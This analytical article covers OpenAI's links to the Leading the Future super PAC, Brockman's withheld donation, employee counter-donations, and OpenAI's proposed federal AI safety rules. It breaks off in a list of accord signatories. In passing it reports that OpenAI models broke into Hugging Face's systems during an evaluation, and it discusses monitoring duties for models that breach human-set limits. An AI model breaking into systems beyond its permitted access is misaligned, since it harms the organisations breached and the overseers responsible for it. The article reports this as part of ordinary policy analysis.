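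The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its role. Its executive director, Sacha Haworth, said nobody could be expected to believe that a super PAC conceived by OpenAI's political strategist and "then funded and launched by its president" was not doing the company's bidding. She called OpenAI and the super PAC "two sides of the same coin" because both opposed the strongest AI safety laws.

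Haworth is right that the two executives' roles should be considered together. Brockman supplied the money and Lehane supplied advice, and each role looks more innocent when OpenAI discusses it alone. But "lies" requires a false statement, and she does not identify one in the June post. "Conceived by" also goes further than the reporting, which describes Lehane as one of several people in the early talks. The claim that OpenAI and Leading the Future wanted the same laws was already partly out of date, because OpenAI had just endorsed the Illinois safety bill, whose audit requirement Build American AI criticized.

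The claim about "visibility" has a different problem, because a company learns things only through the people who work for it. A donor who gives $25 million can normally expect the recipients to take his calls, and the ban on coordination with candidates doesn't prevent this. If Brockman hears about the group's plans as a donor, he still knows them when he is acting as OpenAI's president. OpenAI has not said whether he hears about them.

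Hunt's claim that Moffatt and Vlasto alone decide is compatible with Leamer's remark that the funders have a say, because the two could make every decision themselves and still think hard about what would make their largest donors give again. Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, went further and wrote that, as he understood it, Lehane could "kill" the group in its current form. Page invited corrections, and Obsolete notes that nobody offered one, but a lack of replies on social media is weak evidence that he was right.

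### Whom the group is taken to speak for

"No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views", the company wrote. This nearly settles whether such a group has the authority to speak for OpenAI, because only OpenAI can decide that. But whether other people believe the statement may matter more for a group that tries to influence Congress.

An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon said that Leading the Future and OpenAI's own policy team held "entirely opposite views on certain issues". Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, replied that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants, because OpenAI's top executives fund the group. They may both be right, in which case lawmakers are mistaking the group's position for OpenAI's, a practical problem for the company as well as a reputational one.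 Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher at OpenAI, hoped that the post would help, saying that staff could now show it to congressional offices.

Teddy Schleifer of *The New York Times* is more cynical about personal giving. He argues that its whole point is to let a company "have it both ways" by disowning an executive's donation when it causes trouble and taking credit for it when that is convenient. Any company whose president gives to politics would have this opportunity, so it doesn't show that OpenAI has claimed credit in private.

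In his February interview with *WIRED*, Brockman, OpenAI's president, connected his political donations to the company's mission. The magazine paraphrased him as saying that they serve the mission of developing highly capable AI and spreading its benefits to everyone. This doesn't make the money OpenAI's. A person can believe in his employer's mission and support it in his own time, and a mission that covers all of humanity could include nearly any cause. But his explanation fits awkwardly with the June post, in which OpenAI wrote that employees who donate "speak for themselves". A congressional aide who read the interview would have some reason to think that Leading the Future's agenda was OpenAI's.

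OpenAI's best argument for the distinction is that it protects employees who donate to the other side. In July, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher who had welcomed the June post, gave $5,000. Nobody concludes from these gifts that OpenAI supports Guardrails Alliance, and a company that treated every employee's donation as its own would have to police those donations.

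The comparison is limited because Brockman helps to run OpenAI, whereas a research engineer does not set company policy. Bruce Freed, president of the Center for Political Accountability, which advocates more disclosure of corporate political spending, told Fearn that contributions by top executives "can pose a serious risk to a company". He wants boards to consider the risk to a company's reputation when an executive's giving overlaps with its business or regulatory interests. The overlap is very close in Brockman's case because he gave to a super PAC focused on AI policy.

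### "Astroturfing" and the anonymous accounts

In the June post, OpenAI also wrote that political groups working on AI should be clear about their policy views and honest about whom they represent, and should not use "tactics like astroturfing". Astroturfing means disguising a paid campaign as the spontaneous opinion of ordinary people. OpenAI did not accuse Leading the Future of astroturfing, but Jain read the passage as a criticism of the group's tactics, and news from May explains why.

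Taylor Lorenz had reported in *WIRED* that a marketing agency working for Build American AI was offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. She knew about the campaign because the agency had tried to recruit her. The agency said it reported directly to Vlasto. A week earlier, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, had found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future said an outside vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship.

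Days after OpenAI set its standard, Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI to anonymous accounts on X, and the nonprofit admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind several of them. Two of the accounts appeared to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, while "John Doomer" pretended to be one of them and posted violent language that would discredit them. In one post, "John Doomer" replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the phrase "we don't call 911".

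This was astroturfing, and a fairly nasty kind, since the second account invented an extremist to embarrass the other side. It is less certain how far up the responsibility goes. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* reported that almost everyone spreading the accounts' posts was affiliated with Leading the Future, including Vlasto and Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive. Sharing a post does not show that either man knew who had written it. Build American AI admitted that its vendor ran the accounts, but not that it had ordered what they posted.

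The episode somewhat supports OpenAI's claim that it did not direct the network. "John Doomer" also attacked Sam Altman, comparing him to a caterpillar that murders insects and wears their remains, and the rifle post appeared two weeks before an attack on Altman. OpenAI is very unlikely to have approved an account that encouraged hostility to its own chief executive.

If OpenAI could not see what the network was doing, its president had given $25 million to an operation whose methods the company considered unacceptable, and the company could not tell when the group used them. Brockman and Lehane were better placed than almost anyone to object. Lehane had said publicly that OpenAI disliked the tactics, but by his own account he had not told the group so. When Obsolete sent OpenAI questions for an article on its ties to the group in September, the company did not respond.

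## The second $25 million that was not paid

Leading the Future originally said the Brockmans would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. The couple paid the first half in September 2025. In February 2026 the group told *The New York Times* that the rest would arrive by the end of March, Stan reports, but it had not arrived by the end of June.

The $50 million figure comes from the super PAC. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) also cites the super PAC, not the Brockmans, as the source for the promise. The couple's representative declined to comment to the *Times*, so outsiders do not know the exact terms, including whether the Brockmans attached any conditions.

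Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, wrote in August that the Brockmans "gave a combined $50 million". That figure is the total they had already paid to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc., and it does not include the second $25 million.

### From the May meeting to the September report

By May, some OpenAI employees were unhappy about the donation and the company's lobbying. Transformer, relying on one employee's account, describes a tense meeting that month at which staff pressed Chris Lehane to clarify OpenAI's connection to the group. *The Wall Street Journal*, as summarized by Stan, reported that employees criticized the donation as company leaders' attempt to block AI regulation. Employees had also objected to OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks, OpenAI dropped its support for that bill and endorsed the much stricter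 SB 315.

In an interview the same month, Brockman said he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. The criticism is mild, and Stan's summary doesn't identify the spending he disliked. But his tone had changed since February, when, according to Gizmodo, he defended his political donations while speaking to *WIRED*.

On June 1, OpenAI published a post calling Brockman's donation personal. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview that day, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). Ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he had no plans to give Leading the Future more money.

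He did not announce this publicly. In mid-July Fearn still described the couple's $25 million as half of a $50 million commitment. The decision became public on September 30, when Theodore Schleifer and Mike Isaac of the *Times*, who had obtained the message, reported it.

Brockman wrote the message in June, before OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in and before Lehane called for mandatory federal rules. His decision is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's new position on regulation changed his mind about Leading the Future. Someone reading the news in October could reasonably think that a summer of safety failures had turned him against the group, because the *Times* report came out three weeks after Lehane's call and a day after Brockman signed the White House accord, and Yildirim discusses the news alongside the break-in.

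### What Brockman told staff

Brockman wrote that he felt "terrible about the fact that LTF [Leading the Future] keeps reflecting on the company" and that it had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He said he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it". He wrote that he and his wife had donated $25 million "so far" and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

In this passage, Brockman regrets only the effect on OpenAI. He does not say that Leading the Future is wrong about regulation, that it backed the wrong candidates or that he wishes he had kept his first $25 million. Someone who admired everything the group did, and thought only that it had been unlucky with the press, could have written the same words. The phrases "so far" and "at this time" also leave room for another donation.

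The group had told a newspaper that Brockman would give it $25 million by March. When he told staff in June that he had no plans to give more, he was in effect saying that he would not keep to that schedule and might never pay. Stan is therefore justified in writing that the couple "pulled out" of the donation. Yildirim's statement that Brockman "appears to be severing ties" with the group goes further than what Brockman said.

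"Turn the ship" is the hardest phrase to interpret. If Brockman meant the group itself, he was telling staff that he hoped to change its course. The unpaid $25 million was probably his best means of doing so, which would have given him a reason to leave a later gift possible. This reading also implies that he thought he had some influence over the group, ten days after OpenAI had said that the company did not direct it. Both could be true, since a donor can have influence that his employer lacks, but staff might not have found the distinction reassuring. If he meant the bad publicity, he was only promising to look for a way to contain it. The sentence before is about the trouble the group was causing at OpenAI, which slightly favors the publicity reading.

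His silence about the group's aims doesn't show that he supported them either. He was writing to upset colleagues, and may well have talked about distractions to calm them and avoid an argument about congressional races. The passage Yildirim quotes begins with "I also want to say", so it evidently followed something else, which may have dealt with the merits.

### What employees gave to the other side

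Seven OpenAI employees gave a total of more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, and Fearn names four of them. The table combines her figures with those in Transformer's tracker of donations by OpenAI employees.

| Employee | Work at OpenAI | To Guardrails Alliance | Other political gifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe | Research engineer | $200,000 | $200,000 to Dream NYC and $28,000 to three candidates |
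| Jason Wolfe | Alignment researcher | $5,000 | $14,000 to two candidates |
| Julie Steele | Alignment researcher | $5,000 | $14,000 to two candidates |
| Gabriel Wu | Researcher | $5,000 | $14,000 to two candidates |

All four gave to Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who were running for Congress in New York and San Francisco. Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Dream NYC was a super PAC supporting him. Wiener wrote SB 1047, a California bill to regulate AI developers that OpenAI's leaders had publicly opposed. Cerón Uribe also gave to a third candidate, Manny Rutinel.

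The four gifts to Guardrails Alliance add up to $215,000, so the other three employees probably gave small amounts. Mission Local reports a lower total, $205,000 from two OpenAI workers. It used federal filings through June, and Guardrails Alliance had told *WIRED* about some of the gifts before they appeared in a filing.

Cerón Uribe told *WIRED* that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold private companies accountable. He called the donation an "easy" decision because Guardrails Alliance was pushing back against Brockman and other technology billionaires who, in his view, wanted to keep AI unregulated. Leading the Future disputes that description of its aims.

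Wolfe wrote in June that he disliked "a lot of things I've heard about LTF", but he was reacting to OpenAI's post, not explaining a donation. Fearn gives no reasons for Steele or Wu, though their gifts to Bores suggest one, since Leading the Future was trying to defeat him.

The employees could not match Brockman's money. Guardrails Alliance had received about $742,000 by the end of June, more than a quarter of it from Cerón Uribe and Wu. Leading the Future's main committee had received about a hundred times as much. Fearn suggests that the donors' jobs may matter more than the sums. Sneha Revanur, the founder of the AI policy group Encode, told her that the people who know most about the technology's risks "are worried that we aren't on track to get this right". Revanur also offered an interpretation more favorable to OpenAI, that its employees feel free to oppose their leaders openly.

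OpenAI's president and its politically active employees are unusually far apart on AI politics. Mission Local found that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards, and that five of his employees gave it a combined $2.2 million. At OpenAI, 16 employees gave $86,000 directly to Bores and 17 gave $93,000 to Wiener, while Brockman is the only OpenAI employee in Transformer's tracker who gave to Leading the Future. These donors are a small, self-selected part of a company with thousands of employees, so their gifts are weak evidence of what the average employee thinks. But they do suggest that most of the people at OpenAI who spent their own money on AI politics disagreed with Brockman.

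### Why Brockman did not pay

News reports and Brockman's own remarks suggest three reasons for the change: pressure from staff, harm to OpenAI's reputation, and his own doubts about the group. None easily explains why the money had not arrived by the end of March, because the meeting with Lehane, the interview in which Brockman distanced himself from some of the group's spending, and the Slack message all came later. Employees may have been complaining before May, since Lehane had sent them a memo about political giving in February, but no report connects such complaints to the missed payment. The payment may simply have been late. The group's main committee had plenty of money and did not urgently need more.

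The evidence is better on why Brockman decided by June not to pay. Staff pressure fits, because he wrote the message within weeks of the meeting and addressed it to the people who were complaining. Lovely, drawing on internal Slack messages, makes the stronger claim in a headline that employees "forced" Brockman to back down.

It is plausible that he would give way to them. Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, told Mission Local that AI researchers have "quite a bit of power in the labor market" because their talent is hard to replace. A company competing for such people has a strong reason to end a quarrel over one executive's donation quickly.

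Guardrails Alliance also says that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI caused the reversal. As a new super PAC, it has an interest in saying so, because it needs to persuade donors that opposition works. It probably played little part in the June decision itself. It launched on June 18, a week after Brockman's message, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (2026), and *WIRED* did not report the OpenAI employees' gifts to it until mid-July. If staff changed Brockman's mind, they did it by complaining, unless he had heard privately that they were about to fund a rival super PAC.

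Yildirim emphasizes the public backlash. She writes that association with the group had become "almost poisonous" to candidates, and mentions a late July *Politico* article that called it "the Death Star" of AI politics and a September open letter in which about 100 Democratic campaign staffers urged party leaders to refuse its money. Both appeared after Brockman had written to staff, so they can't explain his decision in June, though they might explain why he did not change his mind again. OpenAI already had enough bad press to worry about by June, including the reports in May about paid influencers and AI-generated "journalists".

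Brockman himself also gave harm to the company as the reason, writing that the group kept "reflecting on the company". This does not really conflict with staff pressure as an explanation, because much of the harm he described was the distraction for his colleagues.

There is much less evidence that Brockman had come to doubt the group. His remark in May shows that he disliked some of its spending, which is a good reason to hesitate before giving more. But if that had been his main reason, he had a strong incentive to tell staff in June, because they disliked the group too and would probably have welcomed hearing that he now shared some of their objections. In the passage that became public, he said only that he felt terrible about the trouble it was causing them.

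The most likely explanation is that the payment was already late, for reasons that aren't publicly known, and that Brockman then decided not to make it because of the complaints at OpenAI.

### Whether he has given since

No later gift from the Brockmans to Leading the Future is known. Fearn reports that the main committee had received $75.8 million by June 30, only about $0.3 million more than at the end of March. Bank interest could account for most of that. A gift between July and September would have appeared in the quarterly report due in mid-October. The Business Index's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Wants AI Safeguards Yet His $25 Million Backs Candidates* (2026), published on October 22, still gave the figure as $25 million, as Rozen had the day before. Citation Needed's fundraising total in late November, which had not risen since February, is better evidence because news articles often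 repeat earlier numbers.

These figures would not reveal a gift to Build American AI, whose donors are confidential. Brockman's June Slack message is slight evidence against such a gift. He told colleagues that he and his wife had given $25 million, the amount in the public filings, so he was not counting any hidden gift. Outsiders have no similar evidence for the months since.

The unpaid $25 million would have increased the main committee's contributions by a third, though the group still had plenty to spend without it. OpenAI still supports at least one cause it shares with Leading the Future. Yildirim, citing Axios, reports that the company is one of the backers of the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new group that plans to work with local politicians on standards for data centers and to prevent moratoriums on building them. Leading the Future has campaigned against candidates who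 support such moratoriums. The alliance is due to begin work in 2027, after the midterms.

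## OpenAI's proposal for mandatory federal rules

The fullest account of what OpenAI wants from Congress is OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a nine-page blueprint that the company published on June 3. Chris Lehane's post of September 9 added a few duties and asked Congress to act before it adjourns, but for most of the content he relied on the blueprint. OpenAI also emailed congressional offices that day, urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to a Punchbowl News report summarized in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. (IAPP is an association of privacy professionals.)

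Much of the plan depends on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it and give it access to classified computers. Developers currently work with CAISI voluntarily, but once it has enough staff and expertise, OpenAI wants Congress to require them to submit their most capable models to it before release.

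### The duties and who would check them

The table lists the main duties OpenAI has asked Congress to impose. "Weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. "Recursive self-improvement" means AI systems speeding up the development of better AI systems.

| Duty | What federal law would require | Who would check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk evaluation | Developers test for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of human control; they add safeguards and justify the remaining risk | The developer, then CAISI for the most capable models |
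| Publication | Developers publish their safety framework and reports on how they applied it, with redactions | Partly the yearly auditor |
| Yearly audit | Large developers hire an outside body to check that they follow the safety requirements | The auditor |
| Technical assessment | Outside experts periodically examine security, internal use of models and progress toward recursive self-improvement | Organizations certified by CAISI, which receives the findings |
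| Incident reports | Developers report critical safety incidents involving deployed models | Not specified |
| Weight security | Developers protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders | Partly the technical assessors |
| Whistleblower protection | Developers may not retaliate against staff who report severe risks or violations | Not specified |
| Government purchases | Agencies may not run unevaluated frontier systems on government devices, or buy products that rely on them for sensitive work | The agencies |
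| Monitoring (added in September) | Developers watch their models for behavior that breaks the limits people have set | Not specified |
| Notice to victims (added in September) | Developers promptly tell any organization whose security their models have breached during development or evaluation | Not specified |

OpenAI wants these rules to apply only to the largest developers. The blueprint sets no threshold for revenue or computing power, but Lehane wrote in September that the rules should cover "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and leave out startups and researchers. He also warned against using them to restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download.

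The plan is vaguest about enforcement. OpenAI wrote that companies should face "enforceable consequences" for breaking the rules, but it did not propose a fine or name an agency to impose one. CAISI would test models and certify assessors, but those tasks do not include prosecuting violators. OpenAI did oppose "blanket safe harbors", which would free a company from all liability for severe harm just because it followed the rules. In the spring, it was still supporting an Illinois bill to shield AI companies from liability.

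### An imagined model, from training to release

Suppose Congress has enacted everything OpenAI asked for, CAISI is ready, and a large laboratory is training a model more capable than any it has released.

The laboratory could start training without a permit, but it would have to secure the weights, monitor the model and share measurements related to recursive self-improvement with CAISI. If the model broke into another organization's systems and read confidential files, the laboratory would have to notify that organization in writing.

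The duty to give notice fills a gap in the June blueprint, which asked only for reports of incidents involving deployed models. The blueprint therefore probably would not have required a report of the most serious incident OpenAI disclosed that summer, in which its models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The September version is still narrow, because the notice goes to the victim and not to the government or the public. Lehane supported federal reporting of "other serious AI incidents" but said OpenAI was still working out which ones.

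Next, the laboratory's researchers might start using the model to write code and run experiments. They wouldn't need an outside test first, because only a public release triggers the CAISI evaluation. The periodic assessors would examine "highly capable internal deployments", but on their own schedule, so the laboratory could use the model for months before they saw it. This gap is odd because the plan treats recursive self-improvement as possibly the defining safety problem of the decade, and AI systems would do that work inside a laboratory before any release.

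Before releasing the model, the laboratory would run its own evaluations and submit the model to CAISI. If, for example, CAISI found that the safeguards did not stop the model from helping with a serious cyberattack and recommended stronger ones, the laboratory could add them or release the model anyway and publish CAISI's findings with its own response. OpenAI wrote that CAISI's role was "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, which OpenAI left Congress to set, the laboratory could release the model without penalty.

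After release, the laboratory would report critical incidents and undergo its yearly audit. A later version would go back to CAISI only if it crossed a threshold for retesting.

The government purchasing rule would give laboratories that want federal customers some extra reason to wait for an evaluation. A model released because CAISI ran out of time might have no recognized evaluation, and agencies could not run it on their systems until it had one. But OpenAI asked only that a model undergo an evaluation, not that it do well. Unless agencies set a stricter standard, a model that CAISI had warned about could still qualify.

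Under the blueprint, then, nobody in government could stop a release in advance. On the September call, Lehane mentioned an alignment-evaluation gate that OpenAI had set up for its own model Astra before broader internal use, but he did not ask Congress to require one. *The Next Web*'s report on the call, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, nevertheless lists mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among OpenAI's requests.

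He did write that governments should agree on "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". This goes further than the blueprint, and stopping development would presumably stop a release too. But he did not say who would apply the bars or whether a company could ignore them, so the June rule against blocking is still OpenAI's only definite statement about CAISI's powers.

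### The three state laws and "reverse federalism"

OpenAI wants Congress to build on three state laws. One of these, California's SB 53, applies to AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to create biological weapons or evading human control, and how they protect their models from theft. They generally have 15 days to tell state regulators when unauthorized access to a model, or loss of control over one, causes injury or damage (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers.

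New York's RAISE Act is a similar transparency law. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, credits New York mainly with showing that a second state could adopt California's approach. Illinois's SB 315 added a requirement for an independent audit, which IAPP's *A view from DC* calls the main difference between it and the other two laws.

Lehane calls this strategy "reverse federalism". States pass very similar laws, those laws become a national standard in practice, and Congress then writes the standard into federal law.

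The strategy leaves OpenAI plenty of room to choose which state laws count. In July, Lehane warned of "mission creep", saying that states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews better suited to federal experts. *The Next Web* points out that OpenAI backed four bills in California but had said nothing about a proposal from Florida's attorney general that would have let the state suspend an AI company's operations. A company can reasonably support some state laws and not others, but "reverse federalism" is then less neutral than the name suggests, because it mostly describes the spread of laws that OpenAI already accepts.

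### How OpenAI's position changed

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed giving liability protections, including pre-emption of state rules on frontier model security, to companies that voluntarily let the federal government review their models. Lehane, then vice president of global affairs, said in an interview quoted by Insurance Journal (2025) that part of the incentive should be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff". Later that year, OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 and warned Governor Newsom in a public letter that small companies often cannot absorb compliance costs.

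By June 2026 it wanted Congress to make a federal law out of SB 53 and its relatives, with compulsory testing on top. On August 21 it asked California to toughen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models during training and evaluation. On September 9 it endorsed four more California bills:

- SB 813, which sets up a process for designating independent bodies to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405, which creates registration and independence rules for AI auditors.
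- SB 1119, which protects children and teenagers who use companion chatbots.
- AB 1864, which requires companies that make synthetic genes, or the equipment for making them, to screen orders.

Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not supported some of these bills before, and said it had reconsidered because of the "recent jump in capabilities". SB 813 is the clearest example, because two months earlier he had warned against leaving technical reviews to the states. He still preferred that Congress require such assessments, but now thought California should start if Congress did not.

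The Hugging Face break-in can't explain the whole shift, because OpenAI had already asked for compulsory testing and audits in the June blueprint, more than a month before it disclosed the incident. The break-in probably explains much of what OpenAI added in August and September, which mostly concerned models that misbehave before release.

OpenAI may also have wanted to reassure regulators and investors, as Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests. The laws would bind the company whether or not its request for them was sincere.

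### What OpenAI wants to happen to state laws

OpenAI has kept asking for pre-emption throughout these changes, but on different terms. Under its 2025 proposal, states would have given up their rules in exchange for voluntary testing. In the blueprint, OpenAI asked Congress to pre-empt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" only if a comprehensive federal framework was "in place".

States would keep their power over matters such as youth protection, electricity and environmental policy, so SB 1119, on chatbots for young people, would probably survive. SB 813 would be in danger of pre-emption because it deals entirely with assessing AI risks. Lehane did not mention pre-emption in the September post, though he wrote that the state bills were "not a substitute for federal regulation" and cited the blueprint as the path to a federal law.

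On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and a federal "floor" that states could exceed. They warned Congress not to give up strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal ones. OpenAI agrees that audits should be compulsory, but it would not let states exceed the federal standard on frontier safety.

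### The missing prerequisites

The most detailed criticism of the blueprint comes from Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a markup that borrows the blueprint's title, examines what each provision would need in order to work. Khan finds that much of this is missing, including an agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement and enough outside auditors qualified to examine a frontier laboratory. OpenAI also did not define "severe risk", on which several of the duties depend.

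OpenAI's own statements show how hard it is to measure recursive self-improvement. In June it saw "early signs" of it in current systems, and described it as AI accelerating AI development. In September, Lehane wrote that AI was already accelerating parts of AI research, but that this "is not recursive self-improvement". The company proposing the rule changed its position on what counts within three months, so a law that required developers to report their progress toward recursive self-improvement would need a much better definition.

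Khan's main worry is that Congress could pre-empt state laws immediately, while CAISI would need years to develop its tests and certify assessors. In the meantime, SB 53 would no longer apply, and the federal rules meant to replace it would not yet work.

In its blueprint, OpenAI partly addresses this by proposing to phase in CAISI's duties and to pre-empt state laws only when the federal framework is "in place". But that could mean when the president signs it or when CAISI is able to run it, and OpenAI did not say which. Congress could settle this with one sentence keeping state laws in force until CAISI is ready. Some duties could also start sooner, since Khan herself thinks Congress could quickly adopt transparency and whistleblower rules modeled on existing laws.

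Khan also criticizes the CAISI test. She writes that because CAISI could not withhold permission, "mandatory" becomes closer to "advisory". She adds that letting developers release a model after a missed deadline would weaken the test most when CAISI was busiest. She accepts that OpenAI's design avoids making a single government body the censor of new models. She considers publicity beforehand and liability afterward workable for most risks, but neither would undo a catastrophe. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late. That seems better than automatic release, and it would still prevent officials from blocking a model indefinitely by never finishing the test.

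Khan reports that Anthropic, another leading developer, proposed a testing system modeled on aviation safety eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. Under that system, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, a power that OpenAI wanted CAISI not to have.

Finally, Khan objects that developers would choose and pay their own auditors, which is the usual conflict of interest in auditing. She argues that government staff could do the assessments themselves because there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine. OpenAI's plan to have CAISI certify outside assessors would help ensure that they are competent, but a qualified assessor could still want the laboratory to hire it again.

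### Would the rules protect large companies?

*The Next Web* argues that OpenAI and other rich laboratories already do everything on OpenAI's list, so a federal law would cost them little, while smaller rivals would have to "build a department" to comply. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, similarly told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the added costs of the August request in California could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. His firm might well sell more if the rules passed, so he was not simply arguing for his own interest. OpenAI made much the same argument to Newsom in 2025, when it sought fewer state requirements.

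OpenAI responds that its rules would apply only to a few rich laboratories. If Congress used SB 53's threshold of $500 million in revenue, an ordinary startup would face no direct costs. The rules would matter most to a challenger growing fast enough to cross that threshold. Khan compares the audits and tests to a "tollbooth" at that point, and notes that OpenAI did not say where the threshold would be or who would pay for the tests.

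OpenAI said that its tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law that imposed similar expense and delays on competitors would help OpenAI keep its lead. It would also prevent a competitor from gaining ground by skipping safeguards, which is one of the main reasons to have such a law. Kimura himself said that the rules might both protect OpenAI and be necessary.

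### Federal bills that OpenAI has backed

Lehane wrote in his September 9 post that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", even if the company would have designed it differently. He did not name a federal bill.

The obvious candidate for such rules was the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, introduced the bill on July 23, and the House sent it to two committees the same day. Under the bill, as summarized in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office, large frontier developers would have to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers their internal use of models as well as releases. A federal under secretary would have 180 days to write rules for licensing the "independent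 verification organizations" that would check developers. The sponsors' June draft called for audits every six months, whereas OpenAI proposed them every year.

On September 15, Lehane told lawmakers at a roundtable in Washington that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, including the audits, but the company did not endorse the whole bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. OpenAI had already asked for yearly audits in June, but now it was supporting them as part of a bill that Congress could pass.

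According to CINA Radio's *OpenAI Backs Bills In US Congress On AI, Biological Weapon Threats* (2026), OpenAI fully endorsed three other federal bills that day: the Scale Biology Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Web of Biological Data Act. They deal with biological threats and data, and would not create the system of tests and audits that Lehane had called for the week before.

In the Senate, OpenAI supported something less definite than its blueprint. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported for Semafor on September 14 that OpenAI was the "most supportive" of bipartisan talks in the Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical and said the talks risked letting the industry police itself. OpenAI's support is some evidence that it would accept a weaker law than the blueprint describes, though a company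 can support negotiations in the hope of improving the result.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI is not known to have endorsed a complete federal bill on frontier safety. At the start of November, VandeHei and Allen (2026) described a "post-election power play" by OpenAI in *Behind the Curtain* and predicted that Washington would be harsher on AI companies after the midterms. Little time remains to meet the deadline Lehane set. This Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed will lapse.

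### OpenAI's requests and Leading the Future's

The table compares OpenAI's requests with the public positions of Leading the Future and its nonprofit, Build American AI.

| Issue | OpenAI | Leading the Future and Build American AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal law | Wants one, with a list of duties | Want a "national regulatory AI framework", duties not specified |
| Who is covered | A handful of frontier laboratories | No known position |
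| CAISI test before release | Compulsory once CAISI is ready | No known position |
| Government power to block a release | Opposes giving it to CAISI | No known position, but oppose rules that "unduly" delay development |
| Outside audits | Compulsory every year | Potentially important, but could become political or ineffective |
| Incident reports | Compulsory | Endorsed state laws that include them; no known federal position |
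| Weight security, whistleblowers, government purchases | Wants federal rules on all of them | No known federal position |
| State laws before Congress acts | Supports several and wants SB 53 tougher | Endorsed New York's RAISE Act and, with a reservation about audits, Illinois's SB 315 |
| Pre-emption | Yes, for frontier safety, with a federal framework in place | Yes; ran a $10 million campaign for it in 2025 |

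The two sides openly disagree only about audits. Most of the other differences come from Leading the Future's silence.

OpenAI and Leading the Future agree most clearly on pre-emption. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasts Lehane's praise for state laws with the efforts of a super PAC funded by OpenAI's president to override them. The contrast is real but smaller than it looks, because reverse federalism also ends with Congress overriding the states. *The Next Web* more accurately describes the two groups' positions as consistent if the question is "which state rules, not whether".

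OpenAI and Leading the Future differ on what states should get in return for giving up their safety laws. Leading the Future's published positions would allow Congress to replace those laws with a voluntary federal testing program. OpenAI's June blueprint would not, although the company had proposed almost the same exchange in March 2025.

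## The voluntary White House accord that Brockman signed

On September 29, 2026, less than three weeks after Chris Lehane asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, Brockman went to the White House and signed a two-page set of promises that no law enforces. The document is called both the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term.

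Trump and six technology executives signed:

- Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI
- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic
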